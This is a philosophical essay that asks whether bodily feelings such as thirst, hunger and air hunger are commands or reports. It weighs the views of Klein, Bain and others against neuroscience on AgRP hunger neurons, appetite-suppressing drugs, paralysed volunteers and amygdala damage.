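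The urge to smoke is harder to excuse than thirst in dropsy. Thirst is useful to most people most of the time, but obeying the urge to smoke is nearly always harmful. One could offer a much looser defence than Descartes gave, that a general ability to acquire new urges is useful but sometimes produces a harmful one.

The urge to smoke may even be accurate, since a smoker's body could be short of nicotine compared with the level it is used to. It also works as an order, because smoking brings the nicotine back up. A smoker who is trying to quit still has an excellent reason to ignore it. If Klein keeps this urge in the class, he can't say that an order is good whenever obeying it restores the quantity it concerns. He also has to consider the health of the whole person.

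### Why does anyone obey?

Patients can know that they shouldn't drink and still be thirsty. In *Thirst in Patients With Advanced Chronic Heart Failure*, nurses describe the pressure on people who are allowed at most 1.5 litres of fluid a day while they wait for a heart transplant. "There is often no other topic," one group of nurses said. If thirst is a command, we need to explain why it so preoccupies people who have decided not to obey it.

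A command alone can't explain why thirst moves the patient to drink. Bain showed this with the example of a five-year-old who orders a parent to bed without dinner, which gives the parent no motivation to go. Gottlieb and Parvizian concede something similar when they say that commands are sure to motivate us if they come from a source we trust. They object that De Rosa's geometrical reports wouldn't move anyone to act, but by their own account, neither would a command from a source we didn't trust.

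Klein explains this by proposing that people accept the body as a "minimal practical authority". He takes the idea of practical authority from philosophers of law and politics, including H. L. A. Hart and Joseph Raz. People who accept an authority treat its orders as reasons to act, without weighing the merits of each one. For example, a driver stops when a police officer holds up a hand, without first checking whether the road is clear. Klein thinks that people accept the body's authority because they care about their bodies, and that this acceptance is innate and hard to overcome.

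Klein's best evidence is pain asymbolia, a rare result of brain damage. People with asymbolia say they feel pain but do nothing to avoid it. In the case reports that Klein describes on The Brains Blog, they also seem indifferent to loud noises, to being threatened with a hammer, and to an oncoming truck. He concludes that they no longer care whether their bodies stay intact, so their pains are still commands but no longer motivate them to act.

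This explains why the indifference extends beyond pain. However, Kononova says that the other homeostatic feelings still motivate these patients normally. If she is right, and the body is a single authority, it is hard to see why its orders to eat and drink should still motivate them when its orders about pain no longer do. Klein could say that people care separately about staying intact and about being fed, but then the body starts to look like several authorities instead of one.

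Bain doesn't think authority would turn a command into an urge anyway. A more frightening person than the five-year-old might well make the parent want to go to bed, but the order would only cause the urge. He says that if imperativists reply that the body's commands are special because they are themselves urges, the comparison with ordinary commands no longer explains anything.

Klein could make the weaker claim that a command causes an urge in someone who cares about their body. But indicativists can appeal to the same care, since "You are short of water" would also move a person who cared about staying alive, so appealing to it doesn't support one view over the other.

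Another objection, from a reader of The Brains Blog, was that pain is less like an order to jump out of a plane than like a push. The reader argued that a soldier is no longer moved by an order once she works out that her commander has no right to give it, whereas someone running from a wolf on a sore ankle will go on limping, however certain they are that the ankle can wait. Klein replied that people never reasoned their way into accepting the body's authority, and that it is hard for them to reason their way out of caring about their bodies. He allowed that some people might manage it through intensive meditation or through living with chronic pain.

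Dropsy makes this reply less convincing. The patient refuses water because he cares about his body. If that care gives the body its authority, it should also remove the body's authority over drinking once a doctor has explained the danger. Klein has to say that nothing the patient learns affects the care behind his thirst. That may be true, but such care is hard to tell apart from a mere push to drink.

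The unpleasantness of thirst may explain more. Bain imagines a malfunction in the pain system that makes a light caress on the back of the hand agonizing. Even someone who knew the caress was harmless would have an excellent reason to pull the hand away, because it hurts. Similarly, the patient with dropsy has a good reason to drink, to stop being thirsty, even if the danger outweighs it.

Kononova doubts that people trust their bodies. They say they feel hungry but don't need to eat, and they drink coffee to suppress fatigue. Pains and itches come and go without apparent cause, which should weaken any trust people have. If obedience depended on trust, some people with unexplained chronic pain should have learned to ignore it, but she sees no sign that pain motivates them less than it motivates others. She relies on everyday observations rather than a study, though most readers will recognise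 them.

Klein could answer that people can accept an authority without believing it is right. A footballer may think the referee's decision to send him off is terrible and still leave the pitch. This is a fair reply about coffee and unnecessary meals, but it helps less with pica, a disorder in which people have a strong compulsion to eat things like chalk, clay or soap. Players would soon stop listening to a referee whose decisions were as strange as an urge to eat chalk. Yet Kononova points out that people with pica feel the urge as strongly as ever, even though they know that chalk isn't food and may be dangerous to eat.

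It is also unclear what accepting the body's authority involves. Bain argues that if it only means being disposed to obey, it hardly explains why people obey. If it means treating the body's orders as reasons, it may be too sophisticated for babies and animals, who also drink when they are thirsty.

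## Hunger: the neurons that drive eating and why hunger is unpleasant

Like the patient with dropsy, a dieter has a reason to obey a command that seems bad, because obeying it would relieve an unpleasant feeling. If unpleasantness motivates people this strongly, imperativists need to explain whether it comes from the command or from something else. Experiments on hungry mice are relevant to this question because researchers can switch the neurons that drive eating on and off and observe whether the mice seek or avoid the change.

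### The neurons behind hunger

AgRP neurons are a small group of cells in the arcuate nucleus of the hypothalamus, named after agouti-related peptide, one of the chemicals they release. They become more active when an animal runs short of energy. According to the review *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, they respond to low glucose and to the hormones leptin and ghrelin. Leptin comes from fat and inhibits the neurons, so they become more active as fat stores shrink. Ghrelin comes mainly from the stomach and excites them. Neighbouring POMC neurons have the opposite effect, discouraging eating when energy is plentiful.

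When researchers activate the AgRP neurons of a mouse that is already full, the mouse eats voraciously. Adult mice that lose these neurons stop eating and starve to death. But mice that lose them soon after birth eat almost normally, so the young brain can apparently develop other ways to drive eating. This is a reason not to assume that hunger is the same thing as AgRP activity, even though the two usually occur together.

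Until 2015, nobody had recorded these cells in an awake, feeding animal. Most researchers thought that the neurons tracked hormones and nutrients in the blood and quietened gradually over a meal. *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2015) tested this by recording the cells' glow, the method that Zimmerman's team later used on thirst neurons. As expected, an injection of ghrelin raised the signal within about half a minute. After five minutes the signal was 71 per cent above its starting level, and it was still high ten minutes later.

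### A signal that falls before the first bite

The researchers gave a pellet of ordinary chow to each of ten mice that had fasted overnight. The signal from the mice's AgRP neurons began to fall as soon as the pellet arrived, and after five minutes it was down by 37 per cent. Surprisingly, an average of 96 per cent of the fall happened before the first bite, which the researchers timed from video recordings. The signal fell this way on the mice's first trial, so they had not learned the response during the experiment.

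The neurons responded little to a rubber stopper about the size of a pellet, or to chow if the mouse was already full. Peanut butter had a bigger effect than chow, reducing the signal by 54 per cent in fasted mice and by 24 per cent even in full ones. If a mouse had already encountered peanut butter, chow did not reduce the signal further. When the researchers put the peanut butter in a container, so that fasted mice could see and smell it but not eat it, the signal still fell by 39 per cent within two minutes, somewhat less than when the peanut butter was within reach. The signal recovered when the researchers took the food away.

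*Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking*, also from 2015, used electrical recordings instead of a glowing protein and likewise found that AgRP neurons fired much less once food-restricted mice could eat. A 2025 study, *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety*, found that food smells activate a different group of neurons, which reduce eating. Smelling food therefore seems to prepare the brain for being full as well as for eating.

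Thirst neurons also quieten early, but only once the mouse starts licking. The hunger signal drops before the mouse has eaten anything, so an imperativist can't say that the order "Eat!" has lapsed because the mouse obeyed it.

The command from AgRP neurons may be to find food. Zachary Knight, whose laboratory ran the experiment, suggested in a UCSF (2015) press release that drugs acting on these neurons might change "the decision to go to the grocery store" rather than the decision to take another bite. *AgRP neurons trigger long-term potentiation and facilitate food seeking* gives this some support. Mice that had lost most of their AgRP neurons soon after birth were worse at learning where food was in a maze and on a board with baited holes, but they performed normally on memory tests that did not involve food. Because mice like these eat almost normally, the neurons seem to matter more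 for finding food than for eating it.

The command is probably closer to "Get hold of food!" than to "Find food!" The signal fell less when a mouse smelled peanut butter in a container than when it could reach the peanut butter, though the mouse had found the food in both cases.

Indicativists have a harder time with hunger than with thirst. They can't say that the neurons report how much energy the body has, because seeing a pellet on the floor changes the neurons' activity but not the body's energy. Chen and colleagues think that the neurons anticipate the nutritional value of the coming meal, which would explain why rich food has a larger effect. But the comparison with a bank's available balance, which helped with thirst at meals, doesn't work for hunger at the sight of food. Salty food in the stomach is already on its way to the blood, like a pending transaction, whereas an animal may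 never eat a pellet it has only seen.

A better report would be "You need food and you haven't got any." It describes the surroundings as well as the body, and it stops being true when food turns up. But it is true in exactly the circumstances where the order "Get hold of food!" applies, so the recordings fit both equally well.

### What keeps the animal eating?

It is puzzling that AgRP neurons can make an animal eat if they go quiet before a meal. Knight's laboratory tried to explain this in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* (2016). The researchers stimulated these neurons in well-fed mice for an hour with no food in the chamber, then stopped the stimulation before giving them food. The mice ate nearly as much as mice that had fasted overnight.

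One minute of stimulation raised the amount the mice ate in the next hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. Longer stimulation had more effect, up to about half an hour. When the mice had to wait 30 minutes between the stimulation and the food, they ate only a little less. Stimulated mice also worked for food in a task where each pellet required more lever presses than the last. On average, they pressed the lever that delivered pellets 223 times and a lever that did nothing 28 times.

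So something elsewhere in the brain must store the effect of AgRP activity and keep the animal eating after the neurons stop firing. Chen, Essner and colleagues (2019), in *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding*, traced this lasting effect to neuropeptide Y, another chemical that AgRP neurons release. Thirst neurons don't have a lasting effect like this.

An imperativist could compare this to a shopping list, which a shopper can keep following after the person who wrote it has left. On this account, the neurons produce a command to eat, another part of the brain stores it, and when the neurons go quiet at the sight of food, only the search for food ends. This is coherent, but it means that the command no longer corresponds to the signal that anyone has recorded. To measure how much information hunger carries about behaviour, an imperativist would first have to find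 where the brain stores the command.

Human experience also suggests that felt hunger doesn't always match AgRP activity. People don't usually stop feeling hungry when a waiter brings their food, and many feel hungrier. If human AgRP neurons behave like those of mice, people must feel the stored effect, or at least something other than the neurons' activity at that moment.

### Does hunger push or does food attract?

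There are two main theories of how hunger gets an animal to eat. In the push theory, which psychologists have long called drive reduction, hunger is unpleasant and the animal eats to make it stop. In the attraction theory, hunger makes food more appealing.

*Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (Betley, Xu and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence for the push theory. The researchers activated AgRP neurons in mice while the mice tasted a particular flavour or were in a particular place, with no food available to relieve the hunger. The mice learned to avoid both the flavour and the place. When the researchers switched the neurons off instead, mice learned to prefer the flavours and places they experienced at the time. Mice also learned to avoid what they experienced while their thirst neurons were active.

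Betley and colleagues call this a teaching signal. A hungry mouse has an unpleasant level of AgRP activity. When it comes across a sign of food, the activity drops, and the relief teaches the mouse to like that sign and look for it again. On this account, the early drop is useful because relief that came only after digestion would be too late for the mouse to connect it with the right smell or place.

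If AgRP activity is unpleasant, mice should work to end it, but Betley's mice wouldn't, and neither would the six mice that Knight's laboratory tested for *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*. Each press of a lever would have stopped the stimulation for 20 seconds. In the thirst experiment by Allen and colleagues, mice pressed vigorously for the same reward. A defender of the push theory might say that 20 seconds is too short to relieve hunger, because the effects of AgRP activity last for tens of minutes. Longer pauses would be an easy way to test this.

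Knight's laboratory then tried the reverse and let fed mice press a lever to switch their AgRP neurons on for five seconds at a time. Mice that had spent three nights with the lever and plenty of food pressed it eagerly. They alternated between pressing and eating, and ate about 1.5 grams in two and a half hours, compared with 0.39 grams when the lever did nothing. They kept pressing even in a session without food, but mice that had trained without food hardly pressed at all. The stimulation was therefore not enjoyable in itself, and the mice seem to have valued it because it had made their food better.

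The laboratory also found that hunger can change what mice like. Eight mice chose between calorie-free strawberry and orange gels. On four days, the researchers stimulated each mouse's AgRP neurons for half an hour, stopped, then offered the flavour it had liked less. By the end, the mice preferred that flavour.

| What the researchers did | What the mice did | Which theory expects this? |
|---|---|---|
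| Paired a flavour with AgRP activity that was still going on | Avoided the flavour | Push |
| Paired a flavour with AgRP activity that had just ended | Came to prefer the flavour | Both |
| Let mice press a lever to stop the activity | Did not bother | Attraction |
| Let mice press a lever to start it, after training with food | Pressed eagerly | Attraction |
| Let mice press a lever to start it, after training without food | Hardly pressed | Both |

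The push theory can explain the change in flavour preference because the gel arrived just after an unpleasant hour or half-hour had ended, and the mice may have associated it with relief. The eager pressing is harder to explain. The researchers argue that animals don't give themselves unpleasant experiences, but people sometimes put up with hunger to enjoy food more, as when they skip lunch before a big dinner or go for a long walk to work up an appetite. A mouse might do the same, in which case pressing the lever shows that hunger makes food better but not that hunger feels good.

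*Motivation Explained* (Rolls, 2016) describes how the attraction of food might work in the primate brain. The first area of cortex to process taste, in the insula, represents the taste, temperature and texture of food in the same way whether or not the animal is hungry. In the next area, the orbitofrontal cortex behind the eyes, some neurons respond to food only when the animal is hungry, and in people the activity there rises and falls with how pleasant they say the food is. On this account, hunger makes the taste of food more rewarding without changing the taste itself.

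Both theories are probably partly right. The 2021 review *Obesity* calls the question still controversial and suggests that AgRP activity may be rewarding when there is food and unpleasant when there isn't. This fits ordinary experience. Hunger is rather enjoyable when dinner is nearly ready, but not when you are stuck on a train with no food.

### Does "Eat!" explain why hunger is unpleasant?

The hungry person on the train and the hungry person in the kitchen both have an urge to eat. If both receive the command "Eat!" but only one is miserable, the command can't be what makes hunger unpleasant.

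Bain had already argued, about pain, that commands are the wrong sort of thing to explain unpleasantness. A shouted order can make someone feel belittled, but then the order causes an unpleasant feeling and isn't itself the unpleasantness. He also considers the suggestion that people obey to avoid getting more commands. If they want to avoid more commands because commands are unpleasant, this assumes what the imperativist was supposed to explain.

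In his early work, Klein held that the content of the command accounts for everything about how a pain feels. He later came to treat unpleasantness as separate. Hunger gives him a good argument for this, since the same urge seems to be pleasant in one setting and unpleasant in another. Bain discusses a stroke patient who described the feeling from electric shocks to one side of his body as clearly unpleasant and wanted it to stop, but denied that it was pain and could locate it only somewhere between his fingertips and his shoulder. This single case suggests that unpleasantness can occur without the other features that normally accompany it. But if unpleasantness is separate, Klein's theory of hunger leaves out the first thing most people would say is wrong with being hungry.

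Barlassina and Hayward, by contrast, explain unpleasantness by a further command, "Less of me!", which is about the feeling itself. This helps explain why, when hungry people can't eat, they drink water, chew gum or go to bed early. These actions don't obey "Eat!", but they may reduce the hunger. The further command also helps explain why mice stayed away from places where their AgRP neurons had been active. The mice that wouldn't press a lever to pause this activity are harder to explain, unless the pause was too short for them to notice.

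Pleasant hunger raises a further difficulty for Barlassina and Hayward. If the person in the kitchen enjoys being hungry, the feeling should carry the order "More of me!", and obeying that would mean putting off dinner. Some people do refuse a snack to save their appetite, but they still eat the dinner. Barlassina and Hayward could answer that the person enjoys the smell and the thought of eating, while the hunger itself is still mildly unpleasant, which seems plausible for most cases.

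A third account is that an unpleasant feeling represents something as bad for the person feeling it. Brian Cutter and Michael Tye have defended this view of pain. On this view, hunger would represent the lack of food as bad. The lack is worse for the person on the train than for the one in the kitchen, so the theory predicts the difference in how they feel. It would also predict that the unpleasantness drops as soon as food appears, as the activity of AgRP neurons does in mice.

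The theory can account for dieters who believe that going without lunch is good for them and still find hunger unpleasant, because the "judgement" in this theory belongs to the experience, not to the person's considered opinion. Hunger could present a missed lunch as bad even to someone who believes otherwise, just as two lines can look unequal to someone who has measured them and knows that they are the same length. The theory explains less well why people would want to get rid of the hunger itself. A pill that stopped hunger would not change the lack of food, and if hunger is unpleasant only because it presents that lack as bad, taking the pill looks like covering up a warning light. Yet a starving person with no hope of food would surely have a reason to take it.

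The mouse experiments count against the view that animals eat only to relieve discomfort, and against the view that hunger has no unpleasant side. But they can't settle what the unpleasantness consists in. The feeling might include the command "Less of me!", it might present the place where the mouse was hungry as bad for it, or the unpleasantness might have no content at all. Researchers observe what a mouse approaches and avoids, and in all three cases it would avoid that place.

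### Hunger for salt

Animals can also be hungry for something in particular. According to Rolls, animals will work for a salty taste without having to learn to like it, but only when they are short of salt. Sweetness is similarly rewarding when they are short of energy.

When an animal needs salt, the command must be something like "Eat something salty!" "Eat!" is too general, since the animal could obey it by eating unsalted grain, which would do no good. The rule is to look for the narrowest goal shared by everything the feeling makes the animal do. This supports imperativism, because it shows that a bodily command can be quite specific without specifying movements. Rolls argues that genes generally specify goals and leave the actions to learning. His test is whether an animal can learn opposite actions for the same reward. If a rat can learn either to raise or to lower its tail for food,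 the food is a goal, because it has no fixed link to either movement. Klein similarly argues that hunger leaves people free to decide how to obey.

Salt hunger gives pure imperativists less support. Like the urge to urinate, it has one cause and one response, so "You are short of salt" describes it as well as "Eat something salty!" does. The attraction theory explains it without either message. If a shortage of salt makes salty things taste better, the animal will choose them over grain without its brain having to represent salt as what it should eat. An imperativist would have to reply that the brain gives the order by raising the value of one taste, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against that reply.

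In 2016 experiments from Knight's laboratory, mice developed an even narrower appetite. Six well-fed mice ate a new kind of pellet after an hour of AgRP stimulation. The pellets had much the same nutrients as their usual chow but were smaller, rounder and smoother. On later days, the mice ate large amounts of these pellets without any stimulation, although they had unlimited chow at home. One session produced the appetite, and a night of free access to the pellets removed it.

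If these mice were under a command, it was "Eat those pellets!", and it didn't reflect a bodily need, since chow would have fed them just as well. People who are full but want crisps are in a similar position. The body may issue commands this narrow after one experience, but a theory that explains hunger by what it does for the body gives little reason why it would. The attraction theory predicts such a specific desire, because the mice had learned that these pellets were especially good.

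### When a drug quietens hunger

Millions of people now take drugs that reduce hunger. Semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates GLP-1, a hormone the gut releases after a meal. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Clinical Use of Incretin-Based Therapies*, it slows the emptying of the stomach and reduces appetite through receptors in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Tirzepatide imitates GLP-1 and a second gut hormone, GIP.

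The review *Nutrition Strategies for Next‐Generation Incretin Therapies* describes a trial by Heise and colleagues in which 117 people with type 2 diabetes took tirzepatide, semaglutide or a placebo for 28 weeks. At intervals, they ate as much as they liked at a buffet lunch. By the end, tirzepatide had reduced what people ate at this lunch by about 310 kilocalories compared with the placebo. People on either drug also reported less appetite on scales that covered hunger, fullness and how much they thought they could eat.

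People on these drugs may eat less because of nausea, a common side effect, rather than because they are less hungry. The two effects seem at least partly separable. Borner, Pataro and colleagues (2025), in *Hypophagia and body weight loss by tirzepatide*, found that animals on tirzepatide ate less and lost weight with fewer signs of gut trouble than animals on semaglutide. A third possibility is that the drugs increase satiety, the feeling of having had enough, which Kononova counts as a separate homeostatic drive. A drug that imitates a hormone of the fed gut might add "Stop eating!" without weakening "Eat!", and people would eat less at a buffet lunch in either case.

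Many people who take these drugs say the most noticeable change is the end of "food noise", a popular name for recurring, unwanted thoughts about food. Food noise is not quite hunger, since people report it soon after a large meal. It resembles a command because it is insistent and hard to dismiss. But Bain points out that if the strength of a pain's command is just how much it grabs attention, then the explanation is attention, and the command adds nothing. The same applies to food noise, since someone who can't stop thinking about the biscuits in the cupboard might be under a persistent order to eat them or might simply find them very attractive.

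What a person loses when hunger fades therefore depends on which theory of hunger is right. If hunger was a report on the body, the person loses some of that information and could go short of food without noticing. If it was an order, the person is freed from an instruction they had probably been trying to disobey for years. If the attraction theory is right, eating should also lose some of its pleasure, which neither of the other theories would predict. The trial by Heise and colleagues can't distinguish these losses because it measured how much people ate at lunch and their appetite, but not how much they enjoyed the food or how unpleasant they found going without it.

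For people who take these drugs, hunger may well become something like the dashboard light that Klein contrasted it with, which a driver can easily ignore. They still eat, but they have clocks, full cupboards and other people who call them to dinner, none of which a mouse that lost its hunger would have.

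## Air hunger: the urge to breathe in people who cannot move

People can put off eating for hours, but hardly anyone can hold their breath for more than a minute or two. If any bodily feeling is a command, air hunger, the feeling of not getting enough air, should be one. In 1990, researchers produced this feeling in people who were physically unable to obey it.

In *Air hunger from increased PCO2 persists after complete neuromuscular block in humans* (1990), Banzett, Lansing and colleagues gave four healthy volunteers a drug that stops nerves from activating muscles. The volunteers were awake and unsedated but completely paralysed, and a machine breathed for them at a fixed rate and depth, using gas with extra oxygen. The researchers varied the carbon dioxide in the gas without telling the volunteers, who rated their air hunger every 45 seconds.

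The researchers measured carbon dioxide at the end of each breath, which gives a good estimate of its level in the blood. At a median of 35 Torr, a unit of pressure, the volunteers felt little or no air hunger. At 44 Torr, slightly above the normal level of about 40, all four felt it severely. They had given the same ratings at essentially the same levels before they were paralyzed. Afterwards, they said it had felt like holding their breath, and they agreed that "urge to breathe" described it.

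Paralysis neither removed air hunger nor made it worse, although many physiologists had thought that the feeling depended on the breathing muscles. One theory was that the muscles have to contract to produce it, in which case paralysis should have removed it. Another, from the 1960s, was that air hunger arises when the brain detects that the muscles are doing less than it signalled them to do, so paralysis should have made it worse.

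Some evidence supported the first theory, because paralysed people in earlier experiments had tolerated long pauses in breathing. *Respiratory sensations, cardiovascular control, kinaesthesia and transcranial stimulation during paralysis in humans* (Gandevia, Killian and colleagues, 1993) reports another test of this, done in a separate laboratory with three people. A blood-pressure cuff inflated on one arm preserved finger movement for the first 20 to 30 minutes, so the volunteers could signal how they felt. Breathlessness rose with carbon dioxide just as it had before the paralysis, and no one could hold their breath for longer while paralysed.

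Seven people is a small sample, and some were the researchers themselves, who might have expected a particular result. But Banzett's volunteers didn't know when their carbon dioxide levels were changing, so expectation is unlikely to explain their ratings.

### Three kinds of breathlessness

Doctors call breathlessness "dyspnoea". Virginia Tech's textbook chapter *Dyspnea* separates it into at least three sensations, though doctors once treated it as one.

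| Feeling | A typical description | Usual trigger | What happens when the breathing muscles do no work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air hunger | "I feel that I am suffocating" | Breathing that falls short of the body's needs | It persists |
| Effort | "My breathing requires effort" | Hard work by the breathing muscles, as in exercise | It seems to disappear |
| Chest tightness | "My chest is constricted" | Narrowed airways in asthma | It persists |

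Air hunger and the effort of breathing can change independently. *Air Hunger* (Banzett, Lansing and Binks, 2021) describes an experiment in which people deliberately breathed 30 litres a minute while the researchers kept their carbon dioxide normal. When a drug partly paralysed them, breathing took much more effort, but their air hunger stayed at zero. When extra carbon dioxide drove them to breathe at about the same rate, they felt air hunger as well.

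In *What do fully paralyzed awake humans feel when they attempt to move?* (1993), four completely paralyzed people tried as hard as they could to breathe in and to use their hand muscles. None described a feeling of great effort. Unlike air hunger, the feeling of effort may therefore require at least some response from the muscles.

Chest tightness has another source. In 2002, researchers put people with narrowed airways on a ventilator so that their breathing muscles could rest, and the tightness remained. Virginia Tech suggests it comes from irritated receptors in the airways, though nobody has proved this.

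Klein lists breathlessness as one homeostatic sensation, but of its several forms, only air hunger clearly has a command. A jogger who notices the effort of breathing may slow down or happily carry on. Someone with a tight chest would like their airways to open, but can't open them at will. An imperativist could suggest that both sensations command "Take it easy!", but then they would be hard to distinguish from fatigue.

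### Why carbon dioxide?

Klein was astonished to learn that the feeling of suffocation comes from a build-up of carbon dioxide rather than a lack of oxygen. He takes this as evidence that such feelings aren't very informative. The paralysed volunteers' experience seems to support him, because they had plenty of oxygen and still felt short of air.

People can also be dangerously short of oxygen without feeling breathless. *Silent hypoxaemia in COVID-19 patients* (Simonson, Baker and colleagues, 2020) discusses patients who arrived at hospital without discomfort even though their blood carried less than 90 per cent of the oxygen it could hold. A healthy figure is in the high 90s. The researchers estimate that three in ten healthy people would feel no significant breathlessness at 76 per cent if their carbon dioxide were normal.

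Competitive divers use this effect by breathing hard before a dive to get rid of carbon dioxide. Their carbon dioxide is then still near normal at the end of a long breath-hold, when their oxygen is extremely low. They often stop because they can no longer think clearly, rather than because they are desperate to breathe.

A lack of oxygen can also cause air hunger. Sensors in the brainstem respond to carbon dioxide, while sensors in the neck respond to both carbon dioxide and low oxygen. All of them increase the brainstem's drive to breathe. Someone who is short of oxygen but can breathe freely will usually breathe more, which reduces air hunger by removing carbon dioxide and stretching the lungs. If a machine keeps breathing constant, low oxygen does cause air hunger. In *Hypoxic and hypercapnic drives to breathe generate equivalent levels of air hunger in humans*, Moosavi, Golestanian and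 colleagues (2003) found that low oxygen and high carbon dioxide caused equal air hunger when they increased the drive to breathe by the same amount.

So Klein's premise needs correcting, and an indicativist can also challenge his conclusion. Breathing too little normally lowers oxygen and raises carbon dioxide together, so high carbon dioxide is a reliable sign of low oxygen. A smoke alarm responds to smoke, but people reasonably take it to mean there is a fire, even though burnt toast sometimes sets it off. In the same way, air hunger could mean "You are short of oxygen" and be wrong in a laboratory.

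A better report would be "You aren't breathing enough for your body's needs." It covers both low oxygen and high carbon dioxide, and it was true of the volunteers, whose machine was not clearing the added carbon dioxide. Klein might object that this only describes the remedy, as "needing to drink" does for thirst. But physiologists can measure whether someone's breathing is keeping their blood gases steady without knowing what the person will do next, so low oxygen and high carbon dioxide have more in common than their remedy.

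How much air feels like enough also depends on what the body is used to. *Air Hunger* describes four ventilator-dependent patients who were used to a carbon dioxide level of only 27 Torr. Researchers raised it to 41 Torr over one to three days, and the patients' air hunger adapted to the new level. The feeling therefore can't depend on the carbon dioxide level alone. It looks more like a response to a departure from a set point, and either a report or a command could be about that departure.

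### A copy of an order

Physiologists have a hypothesis about air hunger that closely resembles imperativism. When the brainstem sends a command to the breathing muscles, it may also send a copy, called a corollary discharge, to the cortex. Many physiologists think that people feel this copy as air hunger.

*Air Hunger* describes some evidence from a paralysed cat on a ventilator. When the researchers paused the ventilator, carbon dioxide rose and the nerve to the cat's diaphragm became more active. After a while, so did cells in the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Their activity rose sharply, much as air hunger builds when a person holds their breath.

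More evidence comes from people with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, a rare condition in which the brainstem doesn't respond normally to carbon dioxide. They can breathe at will and breathe normally while awake. But according to Simonson and colleagues, they generally feel no breathlessness even when suffocating. If high carbon dioxide caused air hunger directly, rather than through the brainstem's command to breathe, these people should feel it.

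Air hunger is a copy of a command, but it may not be a command itself. A manager copied into an email asking the warehouse to send a parcel learns about the request but doesn't have to send anything. Similarly, the copy that reaches the cortex might be a report that the brainstem is signalling for more air. But if the warehouse is shut, the manager may have to deal with the parcel. When automatic breathing isn't enough, the person has to act, for instance by coming up from under water. So the copy could become a command to the person, but the wiring alone doesn't show that it does.

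### A breath that does no good

Breathing in relieves air hunger before it improves the levels of oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood. In a recording that *Air Hunger* reproduces, someone held their breath for as long as possible and then took five breaths of a gas with 8.2 per cent oxygen and 7.5 per cent carbon dioxide. Ordinary air has about 21 per cent oxygen and almost no carbon dioxide. The person's blood gases got worse, but their discomfort fell so much that they could hold their breath again.

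The relief comes mainly from receptors that respond when the lungs stretch. As with thirst, imperativists can say that the person has carried out the order. Indicativists can say that the brain forecast fresh air because full lungs usually mean it is on its way, although here the forecast was false.

People can get relief from air hunger without doing the breathing themselves. Some people with complete injuries at the top of the spinal cord, who can't move their breathing muscles and presumably have no feeling in their chests, get relief when a ventilator gives them deeper breaths, even if researchers keep their carbon dioxide the same. "Get air into your lungs!" is therefore a better description of the command, because a machine can satisfy it. The command can't be "Contract your diaphragm!", because these people get relief without doing that.

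### Orders that nobody can carry out

Denton and colleagues say suffocation brings "a compelling intention to fight for breath", but the paralysed volunteers couldn't take a deeper breath themselves. Klein would presumably say their air hunger was still an order, as he says of pain in a missing hand.

These volunteers are a problem, however, for Martínez and Klein's test, which compares how much a signal reveals about the world with how much it reveals about behaviour. Their air hunger revealed nothing about how they would breathe, because the machine controlled their breathing. It revealed a lot about their carbon dioxide levels, which the researchers could have roughly estimated from the ratings, so in the laboratory the feeling worked as a report.

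An imperativist should reply that the test applies to normal conditions, in which people who feel air hunger can nearly always do something about it, so it doesn't cover people who can't move. This seems right, but indicativists can use the same defence to set aside divers who have deliberately got rid of their carbon dioxide.

People who can't breathe for themselves may also have other ways to obey the urge to breathe. In another experiment, a machine controlled how much air volunteers got, and they rated their air hunger by pressing buttons. The researchers promised to reduce the carbon dioxide at once if anyone pressed the button for "intolerable". Pressing that button was a way to get relief, much as asking a nurse to adjust the ventilator might be for a patient.

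Patients in intensive care don't always get this help. According to ICU Management & Practice (2024), breathlessness in critically ill patients is frequent and often severe, and staff would never accept a similar level of pain. The same source describes breathlessness as potentially far worse than pain because it consistently comes with a fear of dying. If air hunger is a command, fear may be a large part of why people obey it.

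### Air hunger and fear in the brain

Brannan, Liotti and colleagues scanned nine young adults as they inhaled carbon dioxide (*Neuroimaging of cerebral activations and deactivations associated with hypercapnia and hunger for air*, 2001). They compared these scans with others taken while participants rested, breathed at a set pace, or breathed a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen through the same equipment. Air hunger was associated with activity in the brainstem, the hypothalamus, the anterior insula and the amygdala, which is best known for its role in fear. Activity fell in parts of the cingulate and prefrontal cortex.

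Carbon dioxide also widens the brain's blood vessels, which makes scans of blood flow harder to interpret. In *Breathlessness in humans activates insular cortex*, Banzett, Mulnier and colleagues (2000) avoided this problem by keeping oxygen and carbon dioxide constant while restricting how much volunteers could breathe. The volunteers felt severe air hunger and the insula was active again, a result that a change in blood gases can't explain.

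But activity in the insula isn't specific to air hunger. Pain, nausea, thirst and laboured breathing activate it too. *Air Hunger* compares 16 imaging studies of respiratory discomfort. All 16 found activity in the insula, although 13 of them mainly produced a sense of effort. *Blunted perception of breathlessness in three cases of low grade insular-glioma* (2024) reports that people with slow-growing tumours in the insula felt breathlessness less strongly. This is better evidence than a scan that the insula matters to the feeling, although three patients can't establish much.

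Brain damage can also show that an active region isn't necessary. *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein et al., 2013) describes a study of three people in whom a rare disease had damaged the amygdala on both sides of the brain. One of them, known as S.M., showed hardly any fear of horror films, snakes or large spiders. In mice, the amygdala detects carbon dioxide directly and triggers fear. The researchers therefore predicted that the patients would inhale the gas without fear, according to Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"*.

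The three patients each took one deep breath of 35 per cent carbon dioxide through a mask. All of them panicked, and they were more frightened than the 12 healthy people who inhaled the same gas. The University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013) describes the patients gasping and trying to tear off their masks. They said afterwards that the feeling was completely new to them.

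The amygdala is active during air hunger, but people can panic about suffocation without it. Feinstein and colleagues conclude that fear of something outside the body differs from fear that carbon dioxide triggers inside it. To fear a snake, a person has to recognise it as dangerous. The alarm about carbon dioxide may not require that judgement, which would fit Klein's view that people respond to the body's commands without first assessing them.

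The patients tore off the mask, which also suggests that the command is to get fresh air, not just to breathe in. The gas was coming through the mask, so breathing in would have drawn in more of it.

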